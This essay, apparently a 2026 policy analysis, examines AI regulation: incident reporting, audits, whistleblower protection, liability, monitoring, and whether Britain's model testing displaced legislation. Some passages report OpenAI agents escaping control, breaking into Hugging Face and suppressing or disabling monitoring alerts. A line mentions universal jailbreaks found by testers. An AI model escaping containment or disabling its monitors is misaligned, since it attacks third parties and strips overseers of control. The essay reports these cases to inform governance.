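AI safety law usually places duties on the developer of a particular model, which works badly when no single model is at fault. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event behind it. Much of the risk management would therefore have to happen later, as society adopts AI and makes sure that people's needs are met.

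Competition law is the natural way to deal with collusion and market power. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that authorities can't read executives' minds and already judge companies by their conduct. They could judge pricing agents in the same way. But in many countries high prices are illegal only if companies have agreed on them, and two agents may arrive at high prices without any agreement. Legislators would have to change the law to cover such cases.

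Employment law has a similar gap. Under American law, the question is whether an employer's selection method disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial minority. An applicant whom every employer rejects for some other reason may have no claim. Market shares won't reveal the problem either, since models from different vendors can reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their powers to obtain vendors' records, which can show one person's results across many employers.

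Electoral law can limit what AI companies spend on campaigns, and tax law can spread the income from AI more widely. Both have the advantage of not depending on forecasts of what AI will do. For example, a limit on political donations would still be useful if AI changed the economy only slowly.

AI safety law remains the right place to address competitive pressure among developers, because only a common rule lets a careful company slow down without losing its market. The law could also give other regulators information they lack, for example by requiring developers to report which industries rely on their models and to test agents in groups. Competition and employment officials could then use their existing powers to act on it.

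National laws can't do much about the nuclear example, since no authority stands above the countries involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have sometimes worked together to restrain dangerous technologies, through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, but the Montreal Protocol is still in force.

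## Rules that do not depend on a test result

Competition and employment officials don't have to test an AI system before they act against the harm it does. Legislators can write AI safety rules that work the same way. For example, they can require a developer to report accidents or pay for damage whatever its models' test results, and even if the models were never tested.

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the cross-party House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies where Britain lacks such rules. The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public testers and a company disagree about a model's safety.

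### Ten gaps in Britain's safeguards

The committee listed ten gaps:

1. no definition of acceptable harm, and no thresholds for risk
2. no legal power to obtain models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, containment and internal use
5. no evidence of safety before release
6. no duty to report incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
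8. too few safeguards for irreversible releases
9. inadequate liability and compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Some of these gaps weaken testing itself. Government tests would matter much more if there were agreed thresholds and governments had access to models and the power to stop them. But a law on incident reports, liability or whistleblowers could protect people from a model that nobody had tested.

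The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches at once: laws aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It is already collecting evidence on the convention, which it wants the government to pursue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

A general duty to prevent harm would be the biggest domestic change. British health and safety law has imposed such a duty on employers since 1974. They must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and can't excuse a dangerous machine by saying that no rule mentioned it. A similar duty on AI developers would cover dangers missing from every list of tests. But the duty would be vague, and developers might wait years for the courts to settle how much care is enough.

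The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up some of these ideas on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by the committee's chair, includes a transcript in which Burnham sets out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks. Governments should aim for the most benefit from AI while reducing its dangers. Burnham called this the start of a conversation, and the principles have no legal force yet.

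Six kinds of rule can work without a test result:

| Rule | Trigger | Who acts | Sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A serious accident or loss of control | The developer | A fine for failing to report | It usually begins after the harm |
| Independent audit | A fixed date | An outside auditor | A bad finding, which somebody else must act on | The company's own standard may be too low |
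| Whistleblower protection | An employee's concern | The employee | A lawsuit if the company retaliates | It depends on somebody noticing and daring to speak |
| Liability | Injury, deception or a public hazard | Victims or public lawyers | Damages, penalties and court orders | It is slow, and a company can pay only so much |
| Monitoring after release | None, since it is continuous | The developer or a public agency | A closed account or a withdrawn model | Nobody can watch copies on private computers |
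| Stronger public defences | A decision to spend money | Governments, hospitals and software companies | Usually none | They are expensive and easy to postpone |

### Incident reporting

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Large developers that don't report face fines of up to $1 million in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation in New York.

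The length of the reporting deadline could have mattered in July 2026. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal system, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. If a law had required OpenAI to report the discovery within 72 hours, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. With a 15-day deadline, it would have been due by 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The earlier report would have left time to intervene, but it would have helped only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop its tests.

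The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report even the attack. The EU's voluntary code fits the case better, because companies that sign it promise a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

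Near misses are especially useful to a regulator because they come before a disaster. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27 publicly. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, but if they do, the public learned of at most about a third of the incidents.

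When companies have no duty to report incidents, officials have to ask about them. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI asking which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether they were adequate. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the United States, 15 states asked OpenAI for answers directly (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

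### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, even if no accident or suspicion has prompted one. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SB 315 the first state law of its kind.

Unlike an evaluator, an auditor can check whether the company kept its promises, such as whether it ran its tests on time, whether its filters were switched on, and whether its public report matches the private one. This is useful because many failures are ordinary lapses. Anthropic's dangerous-request filters had a gap for eleven months, which an auditor might have discovered by comparing records with the company's policy. But if audits are annual, an average of six months will pass between a fault appearing at a random time and the next audit.

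An audit's result also depends on the standard used. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a very poor framework could pass every year. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, the lowest scored 8%. The company may also choose and pay the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient, as does a tester who wants access to the next model.

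Legislators could require a minimum standard, let a public body choose the auditors and decide in advance what a company may keep from the public. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. The law could let a company withhold trade secrets from the published report but require the auditor to show them to a regulator.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger long before officials do. They may have seen a test skipped or an alarm go unanswered, and they can report an internal model that regulators don't know exists.

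Under SB 53, staff who work on serious safety risks can report to California's attorney general, the federal government or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. If the company punishes them for reporting, they can sue and may recover their legal fees. Large developers must also give anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel a monthly update on the company's response.

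The protection is narrow. It does not cover an engineer who works on billing and happens to learn that a team has ignored an alarm, although general employment law may help. Some staff also own shares, so they have a lot to lose even if they keep their jobs, and may not want to start a scandal just before the company goes public.

On 13 October, the British inquiry first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who told MPs that they had resigned over safety concerns. The MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned AISI and government officials the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Questioning everyone on one day is a good way to expose contradictions quickly, but former employees' knowledge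 goes out of date, and MPs can't inspect a company's servers to find out who is right. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful to a regulator that can demand the records they describe.

### Liability

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no law specifies how. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces a lawsuit against OpenAI and states the principle that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's unsafe experiments.

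Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. It is worth $1 billion to society, five times its cost. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution saves it only $100 million in expected damages, so a company that thought only of money would not take it. Legislators can partly correct this by requiring insurance, if insurers are willing to cover such a risk.

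Victims also have to show who caused the harm. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application based on a score from a start-up's product, which runs on another company's model. The bank, the start-up and the model's developer can each blame the others, and the applicant may never learn that AI was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists uncertain legal liability and the difficulty of identifying causes among the problems with existing British protections. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for a law covering the whole supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said people should know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them.

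Courts are already hearing about harms that government testers mostly ignore. The Florida Attorney General's Office brought what it calls the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The office alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. A case like this can succeed even if the model has not crossed any capability threshold for hacking or biology.

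### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on two general laws that long predate frontier AI, so it tests what liability can do before legislators write more specific laws.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as a factory fouling a town's air. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face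 hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones. The fact that other companies may have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care, but it does suggest that suing one company at a time is a patchy way to set a standard for all of them.

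Some basic facts are in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's technical report, however, OpenAI appears to have made the connection itself on 20 July and informed Hugging Face. A court can settle such a question by examining messages and questioning witnesses under oath. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, which is fast for complex litigation.

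California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, both OpenAI organisations. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would barely affect OpenAI. If it counted a misleading promise to each of a million customers as a violation by both, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

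The orders Bonta seeks may matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its agents, including those running on models it never plans to release. This would give someone outside the company some authority over its internal experiments without a new AI law. Liability can also be preventive, since a nuisance order can require a company to remove a hazard before it causes a worse accident.

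Bonta may still lose. Xinhua reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the intruders accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI can argue that this injured one company, which makes it harder to call a public nuisance. The case may also take a long time. In 2000, local governments in California sued paint makers over lead paint, partly as a public nuisance, and they settled for $305 million in 2019.

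A ruling could even make testing worse. Bonta complains that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while it experiments on its models, but evaluators often have to remove them to learn what a model can do. If the court treated the removal itself as the offence, companies would have a reason to run weaker tests. Requiring strong containment whenever a company switches the safeguards off would do more good.

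### Monitoring after release

Monitoring detects changes that come after a test, such as a customer's new software or a trick attackers have just discovered. A developer that runs its own model can look for suspicious patterns and close the accounts responsible, as Anthropic did when it disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. In the EU, developers of the most capable models risk a fine if they don't keep track of serious incidents.

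Monitoring can fail even on the developer's own servers. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A monitoring system therefore needs at least some parts that the monitored agents can't reach.

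Other harms never appear in a developer's records. If a chatbot worsens the delusions of 10,000 people who end up in 5,000 different hospitals, each hospital sees two cases on average and has little reason to suspect the chatbot. A central agency that received all 10,000 reports would be much more likely to notice the link. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected reports of suspected side effects from medicines centrally since 1964. A similar scheme for AI would produce many false leads, because people who use chatbots also become ill for other reasons, but it could help researchers decide what to investigate.

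### Stronger public defences

Governments can also make attacks less harmful, whichever model the attacker uses. If faster vaccine production halved the deaths from an engineered pandemic, it would halve the expected pandemic deaths from any model that might help cause one, including a stolen model, a foreign one, or one whose danger every tester missed.

Defenders can also focus on a step that attackers find hard to avoid. Someone who uses AI to design a virus may still need to buy DNA, and a supplier that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous one without knowing anything about the model. This works only if nearly all suppliers check, since an attacker will look for one that doesn't. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls for defensive measures against the risks from AI tools for biological design, alongside a flexible regulator for the most advanced models.

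The need is more immediate for hacking. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that rise may come from better reporting. AI can help find the flaws these attacks exploit, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cautions that finding them protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the repairs. A small hospital, for example, may need money for new equipment more than more warnings about flaws.

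These measures don't require any company's agreement, which is a great advantage over voluntary tests. But the public pays for most of them, while the developers receive the income from the models. Governments also find it easy to postpone spending on preparations for a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Which gaps the rules can close

In this table, "main" marks the rule best placed to deal with a gap, "some" marks a rule that partly helps, and a dash marks one that does little or nothing by itself. The row for published weights covers the time after publication. The ratings are judgements about how the rules work, and a particular law may do better or worse.

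| Gap | Incident reports | Audits | Whistle-blowers | Liability | Monitoring | Public defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over developers | – | Some | – | Some | – | – |
| Changes after a test | Some | Some | Some | Some | Main | Some |
| Published weights | – | – | – | Some | – | Main |
| Internal deployment | Some | Some | Main | Some | – | Some |
| Undetected danger | Some | – | – | Some | Some | Main |
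| Harms left out of tests | – | – | Some | Main | Some | Some |
| Structural risk | – | – | – | – | – | Some |

Eighteen of the 42 cells are empty. Five of those are for structural risk, because there may be no incident to report, no broken promise for an auditor to find and no company at fault.

Four cells for authority are empty because reports and warnings give officials information but no power to act on it. Officials still need the power to obtain a model and stop its release. The row for published weights is mostly empty because the developer no longer controls the copies, though a court can still make the developer pay for its decision to publish.

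Audits and whistleblowing do little about undetected danger because auditors and employees know no more about a hidden ability than the evaluators do. The two dashes for harms left out of tests mark the gaps that would be easiest to fill. State reporting and audit laws concentrate on catastrophe, but legislators could extend them to serious injuries from medical advice or emotional dependence.

### Whether several weak rules are worth their cost

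Whether six weak rules add much safety or mostly paperwork depends largely on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose four rules each catch 30% of dangerous failures. If they work independently, together they catch about 76%. But if all four rely on the same company records and those records are wrong, the last three add almost nothing.

Incident reports, audits and monitoring share a weakness, because they all depend heavily on what the company records. A whistleblower who saw the events can contradict those records, and an injured customer can bring evidence from outside the company. Public defences don't depend on the records. A government that already requires incident reports would therefore probably gain more from protecting whistleblowers than from requiring a second kind of report.

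Costs can also stay moderate. The main duties in the state laws fall on large developers (in New York, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue), so a university or small start-up doesn't need a compliance department. Most of the waste comes from overlap, when one accident requires separate reports to several authorities with different forms and deadlines. The authorities could agree on one form and use the shortest deadline. Ritchie and colleagues favour a regulator that works from broad principles. Such a regulator could drop a requirement that proved useless without waiting for a new law.

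Some of the rules, such as those on incident reporting and liability, work against each other. A company that expects its incident reports to become evidence in court has a reason to look less closely for incidents. Aviation regulators had a similar problem with pilots, who were reluctant to admit mistakes when they could lose their licences. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. Legislators could offer AI companies similar protection for reporting near misses, while leaving them fully liable for injuries and for incidents they conceal.

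## The case for starting with testing, and the charge that it displaced regulation

Britain has tested frontier models since 2023 but still has no law regulating the companies that develop them. Defenders say that testing was the quickest way to start and that lawmakers would need its results to write a good law. Critics say that testing gave ministers something to offer in place of a law.

### Why Britain began with testing

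A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued for testing first. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that Britain would learn to evaluate models itself. But it would not "rush to regulate", because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. When the UK government founded AISI, it similarly said that it needed to understand the risks first, and that this would then inform regulation.

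Testing could start almost immediately. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until more than five years later. By then AISI, which Sunak announced in October 2023, had tested dozens of models.

Testing also brought expertise into government. According to the AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, over four times as many as in early 2024. A new regulator would have needed many of the same people before it could judge a company's claims.

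*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compared this to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but it also supports the charge that testing displaced regulation, because the 1833 Act gave inspectors the right to enter factories, while AISI's staff have to ask for access.

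Defenders also argue that companies cooperate with AISI because it can't punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Cooperation seems to have helped. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safety rules on almost any request. A few generations of models later, they needed several hours. AISI can't take all the credit, since companies were also improving their own safeguards. It could also still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

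Finally, AISI can change its tests without waiting for Parliament. But a minister can change its remit just as easily, as happened in 2025, when AISI had to stop focusing on bias. The Tony Blair Institute proposes a narrow bill that would keep most of the flexibility to change tests by leaving thresholds, tests and reporting formats to a competent authority. The need to adapt quickly is therefore a much better argument for writing a law carefully than for having no law.

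### Reassurance without authority

Some experts rejected Sunak's reasoning immediately. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view of how little people understood AI "overly bleak". Researchers had already spent years studying AI's social and ethical risks and how to reduce them.

The fullest early criticism was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after the summit. It compared voluntary testing to a system in which drug companies set their own standards and regulators could not refuse a drug. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version of a model and the public gets another. The institute concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

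Companies have fixed dozens of flaws that AISI found, even though AISI had no such powers, so "only meaningful" goes too far. The criticism is much stronger for findings that a company would rather not act on.

Gabriel Mukobi's *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024) questions whether understanding risks better leads to better protection. Mukobi also points out that time spent on evaluations is time not spent on other safety work. The same could be true of ministers and officials who might otherwise have been drafting a bill.

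The charge of false reassurance fits what Sunak said better than what AISI did. He told the British people they should have "peace of mind" about the country's protections, while AISI's founding document ruled out certifying any system as safe. The public doesn't seem to have concluded that a law was unnecessary. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* cites a poll in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator, and a 2026 poll in which 85% wanted stronger laws. Ritchie is campaigning for a regulator, but that probably doesn't account for majorities this large.

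### The bill that never came

By May 2024 Sunak's government had accepted that it would eventually need legislation, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted at the time. Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, its government said in the King's Speech that it would seek appropriate legislation but named no bill.

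According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The commitments companies made at Seoul include testing before release, so enforcing them would have made such testing compulsory. ControlAI says the government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. By early December 2026 the government had done neither.

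At Labour's conference in September 2026, Narayan said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and wanted countries to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). But he also refused there to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

Narayan's reason was that Britain had already, in effect, banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could evade human control. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material could be sued by the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. The models that worry British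 officials also come mostly from the United States and China, where British copyright law does little to restrict developers.

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That month, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, Britain could gain a right to test models through a cybersecurity law, without passing the AI bill that Labour promised.

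Meanwhile, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

### Restraint in exchange for access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. He feared that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also thought it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

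British businesses and public services could lose the ability to buy the models. Separately, AISI could lose its early access to them, which officials fear a new regulator would endanger, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

Britain can't force a foreign AI company to sell there, so customers could lose access to its products. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models out of the EU, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) points out that British organisations mostly use AI through subscriptions and cloud services, so a withdrawal could affect many industries at once.

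But a developer would have to give up its British income to avoid the law. Suppose it makes £300 million a year in profit from British customers, and a testing duty would cost it £20 million. Leaving would cost 15 times as much as complying. The company might decide differently if officials could hold back every new model for a year, so the risk of it leaving depends heavily on how strict the law is. Liam Byrne, whose committee listed the gaps in Britain's safeguards, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

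AISI's early access is more fragile, because a company could stop showing AISI its unreleased models and still sell in Britain. Ritchie takes this concern seriously, and would keep AISI and the regulator separate and strictly limit what they could tell each other, as Britain already does in financial services. He also expects cooperation to weaken even without a regulator. Once AISI warns a company about a new danger, the company can no longer plead ignorance if an injured customer sues, so it may prefer not to have the model tested.

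Holding back from legislation has not made Britain's access secure. AISI still lost early access to new American models in September 2026, at the White House's request. Britain may have got it back sooner because it had been accommodating, but nothing on the public record shows this.

Ministers' reasons for waiting have also changed. In 2023 Sunak said the government didn't yet know enough to regulate, which should become less true as AISI tests more models. In 2026 Reynolds said regulation could lead to Britain losing access to models. That risk matters more as models become more useful and more dangerous, so a government that accepts this reason for waiting may never find a good time to legislate. Reynolds's statement is the best evidence that testing by consent has made Britain dependent on the companies it examines, although Reynolds was also worried about losing the products themselves.

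The government would prefer an international agreement, which it hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. That would answer Reynolds's objection that no country can pass such a law alone. But the White House has reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules, as Stan notes, so waiting for an agreement gives Washington considerable influence over when Britain acts. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has not ruled out introducing protections before the talks conclude.

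Not everyone in government shared Reynolds's position. The day before he spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, proposed that independent evaluation become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines, including for open-weight models.

### What later laws took from 2023

If testing was meant to prepare the ground for legislation, its methods should appear in later rules. Many of them do, mostly outside Britain.

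| Practice in 2023 | Later rule |
|---|---|
| The UK government asks companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley | California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks |
| Anthropic ties safeguards to capability thresholds | Companies that sign the EU code define levels of risk by what a model can do, and California's developers must describe their thresholds |
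| OpenAI tracks hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy | The EU code names hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks that signatories must assess |
| Biden's order applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | California uses the same figure |

A resemblance between laws and company practice doesn't prove that legislators copied the companies, since both drew on the same research. But the frameworks fairly clearly began with companies, which had been writing them voluntarily for more than two years when California made them compulsory for large developers. In Europe, negotiators agreed the main rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, when there was little practice to learn from. They left much of the detail to a code of practice, whose drafters could draw on more than a year of company frameworks and government tests.

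This supports the claim that early testing would help later legislation. But these rules also keep a weakness of the earlier practice, because companies still largely set their own thresholds. Making an existing practice compulsory is easier than inventing a stricter one, partly because companies that already follow it have less reason to object.

### What governments would otherwise have done

No one can observe what governments would have done without testing. Sunak explicitly offered testing as an alternative to early regulation, which supports the charge that it displaced regulation. But he said in the same speech that his government would always presume in favour of innovation, so without AISI, Britain might have had no AI law and no testing either.

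The EU joined the Bletchley agreement on testing and passed its AI Act the following year, which shows that a government can pursue both testing and regulation. It does not show that Britain would also have legislated. The EU had been working on its law since 2021, and its market is more than six times the size of Britain's, so companies have much more to lose by leaving.

California provides the most direct evidence of displacement. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He called for rules based on evidence and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. His other objections included the bill's focus on the most expensive models. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. Testing may therefore have helped to delay and weaken a law, but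 it did not prevent one. California is a poor guide to whether Britain would lose access, since several leading developers have their headquarters in the state.

Comparing the United States before and after January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, also shows very little about whether testing displaced regulation. Congress still passed no frontier AI law, which might suggest that testing had never been the obstacle. But Trump opposed such laws, and the government's testing institute survived under another name.

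The most useful comparison is between Britain in 2024 and in 2026, because its politics changed much more than its market or its dependence on foreign models. Labour promised binding rules after AISI had been testing models for months, so testing did not stop politicians from wanting a law. Their later reluctance had more to do with access to models and American policy. The clause in the cyber security bill could show how justified that reluctance is. If Parliament passes it and companies still share their models early, Reynolds's argument will be much harder to defend.
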